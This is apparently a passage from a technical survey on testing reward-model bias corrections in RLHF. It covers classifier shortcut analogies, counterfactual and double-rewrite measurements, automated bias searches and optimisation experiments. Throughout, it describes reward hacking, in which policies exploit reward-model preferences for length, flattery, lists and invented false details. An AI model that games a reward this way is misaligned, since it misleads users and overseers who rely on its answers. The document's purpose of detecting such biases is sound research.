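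The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues are misleading, compared with accuracy on images that have the same mix of cues as the training data. The ranges cover four methods that reduce reliance on a cue if someone labels it in the training images.

| Cues labelled for the correction | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
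|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | −9.8 to +2.2 | −36.4 to −13.6 | −58.9 to −25.2 |
| Object | −60.2 to −19.1 | −8.6 to +2.8 | −64.9 to −35.8 |
| Both | −10.9 to −2.2 | −6.9 to −0.3 | −45.2 to +0.4 |

With every method, correcting one cue made the classifier do worse when only the other cue was misleading. But when both were misleading, which was the hardest setting, correcting one cue reduced the loss in all eight cases.

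*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives this pattern from a linear classifier that adds up weighted evidence. In one version of the theory, a cue that is right with probability p gets the weight log(p / (1 − p)), so the background and the object, which are both right 95% of the time, each get 2.94. Suppose the car's own appearance is right 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.20. If only the object is misleading, the background cancels it out and the total is 2.20, so the classifier gets the image right. After a correction removes the background cue, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

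In this example, the weight on the object never changed. The classifier only lost the accidental help of the background, much as the policy in the Gaussian model lost the accidental benefits of rewarding length. Li and colleagues interpret their results as greater reliance on the uncorrected cue, but some of their figures fit Alavi's explanation well. If a correction removes the object cue completely, a misleading background should cause the same loss whatever the object is. For two of the four methods, the loss with one misleading cue is within 2.2 points of the loss with both. The other two methods apparently removed the labelled cue only in part.

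The effects were much smaller on ordinary photographs. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, many training pictures of cartons have a watermark, so classifiers learn to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points with standard training, and by 36 after a correction for reliance on texture. The six-point difference amounts to only three of the 50 carton images in the test set.

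The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones. But these experiments are only an analogy for reward hacking, because a classifier has no control over the images it receives, while a policy writes the answers that the reward model scores.

### When one correction would be enough

In Alavi's linear classifier, one correction is enough if the genuine feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together. Suppose the car's own appearance were right 97% of the time, which gives it a weight of 3.48. That is less than the two cues combined (5.89) but more than either alone, so correcting one would be enough. At 90%, both would need correcting. When shortcuts have unequal weights, it makes sense to correct the heaviest first, so a length correction is most likely to be enough when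 length is by far the largest bias.

If the correction relies on rewritten examples, the rewrites also have to preserve the genuine content. In the 97% example with one cue corrected, Alavi's formula predicts that the remaining cue will outweigh the genuine feature if more than about 2% of the rewrites change that content by mistake. The formula matched his simulations closely, but he did not test it on reward models. An error rate of a few per cent could therefore matter for counterexamples written by a language model, such as those that Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

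A correction for a known bias must also work when the reward model compares answers to the same prompt, including the unfamiliar answers that an optimised policy writes. The corrected model must still reward useful detail enough for the policy to improve overall.

The remaining biases must also stay small under optimisation. This is harder to guarantee for a reward model than for a classifier, because a policy can often keep adding more of a spurious feature, whereas correctness has a limit. If a reward model gives three points for correctness and half a point for each bulleted list, a wrong answer with seven extra lists scores higher than a correct one. The model would still rank most ordinary answers properly, since few differ by seven lists. Removing one bias would then be enough only if optimisation were mild enough to keep such answers rare.

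## How to test for what a correction leaves behind

After correcting a reward model for length, a developer will normally check whether the score still rises with length and whether benchmark accuracy has dropped. A correction can pass both checks and still leave a policy free to exploit hedging, flattery or some habit nobody has thought of. Testing for these remaining biases takes three steps: measuring the known ones, searching for unknown ones, and optimising policies against the reward model to see which they exploit. The first two steps only involve scoring answers, so they take much less compute than training, and they provide the list of features to measure in the third.

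The developer should run every test on both the original and the corrected reward model, to distinguish biases that were already there from those the correction made worse.

### Step 1: measure the known biases

Tests for remaining length bias should compare answers to the same prompt, because the correlation between length and score across all prompts can be near zero even when longer or shorter answers to a given prompt still score higher. The other tests use counterfactual pairs, which are two answers that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature.

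| Feature | How to make the comparison | Result without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Shuffle the answer options with a program | The same option scores highest |
| Formatting | Strip bold or list markers with a program | Both versions score about the same |
| Hedging | Give one version a hedge and the other a neutral opening of equal length | The hedge lowers the score of right answers and raises that of wrong ones |
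| Agreement | Keep a right and a wrong answer fixed and change the opinion the user states | The right answer keeps its lead |

After a reward model's length bias has been corrected, a test of how it scores hedging needs a neutral opening as a control. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds seven words to an answer, and an overcorrected model might lower the score because of the added length rather than the doubt. "To answer the question you asked me" also adds seven words but expresses no doubt, so comparing the two versions separates the effect of the hedge from the effect of length.

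The correction may also have changed the scale of the scores. Suppose a hedge lowered an answer's score by 1 point before the correction and lowers it by 0.8 points after, while the typical gap between two answers to the same prompt shrank from 4 points to 2. The penalty is smaller in points but has grown from a quarter of the typical gap to two fifths. The developer should report both measures, because training with a fixed β depends on the penalty in points, while best-of-N selection depends on its size relative to the gap.

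Results also depend on the prompts. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested seven formatting features on Skywork Llama 8B, the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. On 512 varied prompts, it favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. This preference isn't necessarily a bias, since a reader may well want a list in a how-to guide, but a test on the varied prompts alone would have missed it.

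### Why one rewrite is not enough

A program can strip bold text without touching anything else. Changing most other features requires a language model to rewrite the answer, and the model often changes things it was told to leave alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else it was asked to change. They therefore rewrote each answer twice and compared the two rewrites, a method Bharadwaj and colleagues also used for their pairs.

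In one example, a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typos gets a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant but also fixes the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrites the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stay fixed and the score stays at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect from the opening vowel.

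If Re(y, with) is a rewrite of answer y that has the feature and Re(y, without) a rewrite that lacks it, the estimate for an answer that already has the feature is

R(Re(Re(y, without), with)) − R(Re(y, without))

and for an answer that lacks it

R(Re(y, with)) − R(Re(Re(y, with), without))

Averaging over all answers gives the feature's effect on the score. The two formulas can give different averages, because adding a feature may not have the opposite effect to removing it. The second formula, which measures the effect of adding the feature, is probably more relevant to reward hacking, since optimisation mostly pushes a policy to add features that its answers lack.

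Reber and colleagues tested the method by taking reviews that began with a vowel and putting typos into a growing share of their words. The true effect of the first letter should be about zero throughout. As the typos increased, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. The method is also affordable, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

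The estimate is provably unbiased if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. Typo correction fits these conditions well, but length does not, because a model that lengthens an answer may introduce new facts or mistakes, while one that shortens it may delete the explanation. These errors do not cancel, so someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites.

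The double rewrite helps determine how much length bias there was to correct. Reber and colleagues applied it to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias may come from other differences between long and short answers. If so, a developer who estimates the correction from the plain comparison would remove too much.

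One of these models was OffsetBias, the version of FsfairX fine-tuned to counter length and several other biases. The double rewrite suggested that its length bias had improved less than the plain comparison implied, and that it may have started to penalise complexity. The length correction may not have caused this penalty or the model's stronger preference for lists, but a developer who tested only for length would not have noticed the penalty.

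### Step 2: search for biases nobody listed

Wang and colleagues automate the search with language models. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average while an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or questions about the assistant's political opinions:

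1. Several open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers and scores and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions do not mention bias, so that it won't simply list the biases it has read about.
3. A rewriting model adds each feature to answers and removes it from them, and the reward model and the judge compare the two versions.
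4. The search keeps the features that best combine a higher score with the judge's disapproval. A language model writes variations of them, and the cycle repeats.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the surviving features that passed a statistical test on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies. They also removed duplicates and anything a person would not mind, which left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, the reward model preferred 10 of the 17 and the judge disliked the same 10, both at the 1% significance level.

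The candidates included ending with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and putting three spaces between words. The search found the triple spaces by accident, and someone listing likely biases would probably not have thought of them. A typo in one sampled answer led to the suggestion that the reward model favours spelling mistakes. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40 points, but a later variation, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91.

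Another, more worrying candidate from the search is that the reward model seems to give higher scores to invented quotations from officials when users ask about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature, specific but false details about the event. Adding them raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning a comparison on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the judge preferred the invented details only 16% of the time.

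A policy could easily learn to invent such details, but it might never learn to use triple spaces, because an ordinary language model almost never writes them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their biases may be too far from normal text for a policy to find. The search cannot rank the biases by how dangerous they are, which is one reason to optimise a policy afterwards.

The search also does not count a feature as a bias if the judge shares the reward model's preference for it or is neutral about it, as with the "Okay" at the start of the counselling replies. Wang and colleagues planted biases to test whether the second stage would suggest them, with only ten trials per condition. It often did, even when the planted bias was small compared with the random noise they had added, but it did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature. The developer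 should therefore repeat the search on answers that best-of-N has selected using the corrected reward model's scores, since those answers will contain more of whatever the model rewards. Dynalize looks for habits during training for much the same reason.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest the features. This explainer reads two answers that the reward model has scored and describes a feature that might explain why one scored higher. A second language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The explainer learns from these results.

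This two-way test is better than the double rewrite for discarding false suggestions, but worse for measuring small effects. Suppose a feature itself adds t points to the score, and the rewriting model's accidental changes add e points each time. Adding the feature changes the score by t + e, and removing it changes the score by e − t. Both changes go in the expected direction only if t is larger than the size of e. If bold text adds 0.3 points and accidental polishing adds 0.5, adding bold raises the score by 0.8, but removing it also raises the score, by 0.2, so the feature fails. The double rewrite would give the correct value of 0.3.

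Most explanations that sound plausible fail the two-way test. With FsfairX as the reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed. The best of the trained explainers reached 48%, up from 32% before it learned from the test results. So a language model's explanation of why an answer scored well is only a suggestion, even if it sounds convincing.

He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B to list six likely biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, adding related topics, assertive wording, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. A single measure of confidence may miss the last two, because a policy could become more assertive in some answers and add made-up percentages to others while its average confidence hardly changed.

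A search for remaining biases is more useful if it describes each feature in a form that a program can check. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to write each suspected shortcut as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. It keeps the features that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then edits each feature out of examples to see whether a classifier's prediction changes. Of ten features associated with the labels in a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifiers BERT and RoBERTa relied on nine and six, respectively. An association in the training data therefore does not show that a particular model has learned it. *UNMASK* also looks for such associations in the RewardBench 2 data, but it runs the editing test only on classifiers. A developer can use such code to check every answer a policy writes with very little computation.

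### What fixed benchmarks can predict

A good benchmark takes less compute than training policies, but it may not be an adequate substitute. RM-Bench, which includes wrong answers written in an attractive style, comes closest to testing for leftover biases, provided that the developer reports its hard and easy pairs separately. But no policy was trained to make those answers score highly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues more generally that during training a reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts, so its accuracy on other answers can mislead.

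Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the outcome. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on data with a different share of the labels flipped at random. Each reward model in turn played the part of true quality while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they calculated

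(quality gained by optimising the substitute) / (quality gained by optimising true quality directly)

and compared this with the substitute's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The rank correlation was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could still end up quite far apart.

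These figures may overstate how well accuracy can evaluate a bias correction. The experiment used random label flips, which make a reward model noisier, and accuracy measures noise well. It did not test a length correction, which replaces one systematic error with a smaller or different one, often with hardly any change in accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also looked for better test sets. Using answers from the policy's own starting model did not reliably help. The correlation fell to 0.64 under best-of-N and rose only to 0.65 under PPO. For PPO, accuracy was more predictive when the preferred answers in the test pairs ranked near the top. This makes sense because a heavily optimised policy mostly writes high-scoring answers, so the reward model has to distinguish good answers from those that only look good. Testing more answers per prompt also helped.

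*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduces a benchmark chosen for its correlation with results after training, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.77. It also suggests that a reward model's worst performance may predict those results better than its average performance. The setup differs too much from Wen and colleagues' to compare the figures directly, but this correlation also leaves much of the variation in results unexplained.

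*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested its own benchmark in the same way. Four reward models that shared the policy's base model and had suitable training prompts scored between 60.0 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but their average results differed by no more than about two points with either PPO or best-of-N. Reward models built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different prompts, could score well on the benchmark and in best-of-N but did worse in PPO. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest PPO policy.

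A developer should not rely on best-of-N sampling alone. It takes little compute and reveals many problems, but a reward model that selects good answers from an ordinary policy may still reward bad answers when it is used to train a policy.

### Step 3: optimise with and without the correction

The developer needs at least two reference policies from different model families, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. For best-of-N, each policy could generate 64 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The original and corrected reward models select from the same 128,000 answers, so chance differences in sampling do not affect the comparison. Selecting from the first 4, 16 and 64 answers to each prompt shows whether quality starts to fall as optimisation gets stronger.

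The next step is to do short PPO or GRPO runs with the original scores, a half-strength correction and a full-strength correction, each tested with two reference policies. Running each combination four times requires 24 runs in total. Four repetitions may still be too few, given the wide intervals in the length-penalty experiment.

The half-strength runs help to identify overcorrection, for which Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case weakening it helps, or it may target something that made responses better, in which case weakening it generally does not solve the problem. They tell these apart by measuring how quality changes with the strength of the correction. If quality improves at half strength and drops at full strength, the correction is probably too strong. If quality falls from the start, the correction is probably removing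 something useful.

Corrections that involve retraining also need a control model retrained on the same amount of ordinary data. In one study, He and colleagues fine-tuned three reward models on examples that countered the biases they had found, and fine-tuned copies on an equal number of ordinary preference comparisons. On a benchmark of reward hacking, the ordinary comparisons alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Without that control, the whole gain would have looked like the effect of removing the biases. They scored the results only on fixed benchmarks, so the control still needs to be tested with policies trained against the reward models.

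After optimisation, the developer measures every feature from the first two steps in the policies' answers. Programs can count the simple ones. Shinoda and colleagues, for example, count characters to measure length and line breaks to measure paragraphing. Lamparth and colleagues ask for measurements of at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the size of the scores before and after the correction and the results under at least two reference policies.

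The developer needs a measure of true quality that does not share the reward model's biases. Questions with checkable answers are the safest, provided that the policy writes out its answers, since multiple-choice scores did not show the damage in the length-penalty experiment. For open-ended prompts, the developer can test the judge on the counterfactual pairs from the first step to find out which of the reward model's biases it shares.

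Length-controlled AlpacaEval, the source of many of the win rates in this field, covers part of this. Unlike fixed benchmarks, it evaluates what the policy writes, and it adjusts for length so that a judge's preference for long answers doesn't count against a successful length correction. But it gives a single quality score, which doesn't show whether the policy has become more confident, more flattering or more likely to use lists.

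An invented set of results shows how to read the measurements.

| Measure | Reference policy | Optimised on original scores | Optimised on corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 200 | 320 | 210 |
| Answers with lists | 30% | 50% | 36% |
| Wrong answers stated without a hedge | 60% | 58% | 75% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 64% | 59% |

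The correction removed most of the extra length, and the use of lists fell back towards its original level, presumably because lists had made answers longer. Flattery is a residual bias, because optimisation increased it and the correction made no difference. Unhedged mistakes rose well above their level in both other policies while accuracy fell, which looks like harmful bias substitution.

Accuracy could still have fallen because of overcorrection, which left the answers too short to work through a problem. To help separate the two explanations, the developer can also remove the reward model's penalty for hedging and train again on the length-corrected scores. If accuracy recovers, the reward for confidence probably contributed to the drop. If unhedged mistakes become rarer but accuracy stays at 59%, brevity is the more likely cause.

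With 1,000 questions per policy, a five-point difference in accuracy is only just larger than chance would produce if the two sets of results were independent. Using the same questions for both policies usually narrows the margin of error, but results also vary between training runs. Testing many features makes false alarms likely, so the developer should decide before the experiment how large a change in each feature will count.

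### How published corrections measure up, and what a pass means

Lamparth and colleagues checked the 30 works in their survey against their own version of this standard, and none had all the evidence it requires. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' re-tests. Twelve others found that the optimised policy's quality had improved, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's quality.

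The count of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lamparth and colleagues set a demanding criterion themselves, after most of these works had appeared. Their own re-tests of two corrections would not meet it, since length was the only spurious feature they tracked. A work can also miss the criterion even if its correction succeeded. The 12 works with better policies may include complete successes, but their published results cannot distinguish those from improvements that came with a new bias. The 13 works without policy results are the more serious gap, because for them even an overall improvement is unproven.

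A correction that does meet the standard has passed a limited test, showing what Lamparth and colleagues call "no substitution within the measured panel". The result applies only to the listed features, the reference policies and prompts in the experiment, and the amount of optimisation the developer used. A policy trained for ten times as long may produce answers that none of the tests covered, and a habit that nobody measured could have spread in the runs that passed. Reading a few hundred of the optimised answers and running the automated search on them again is the easiest way to find such a habit before users do.
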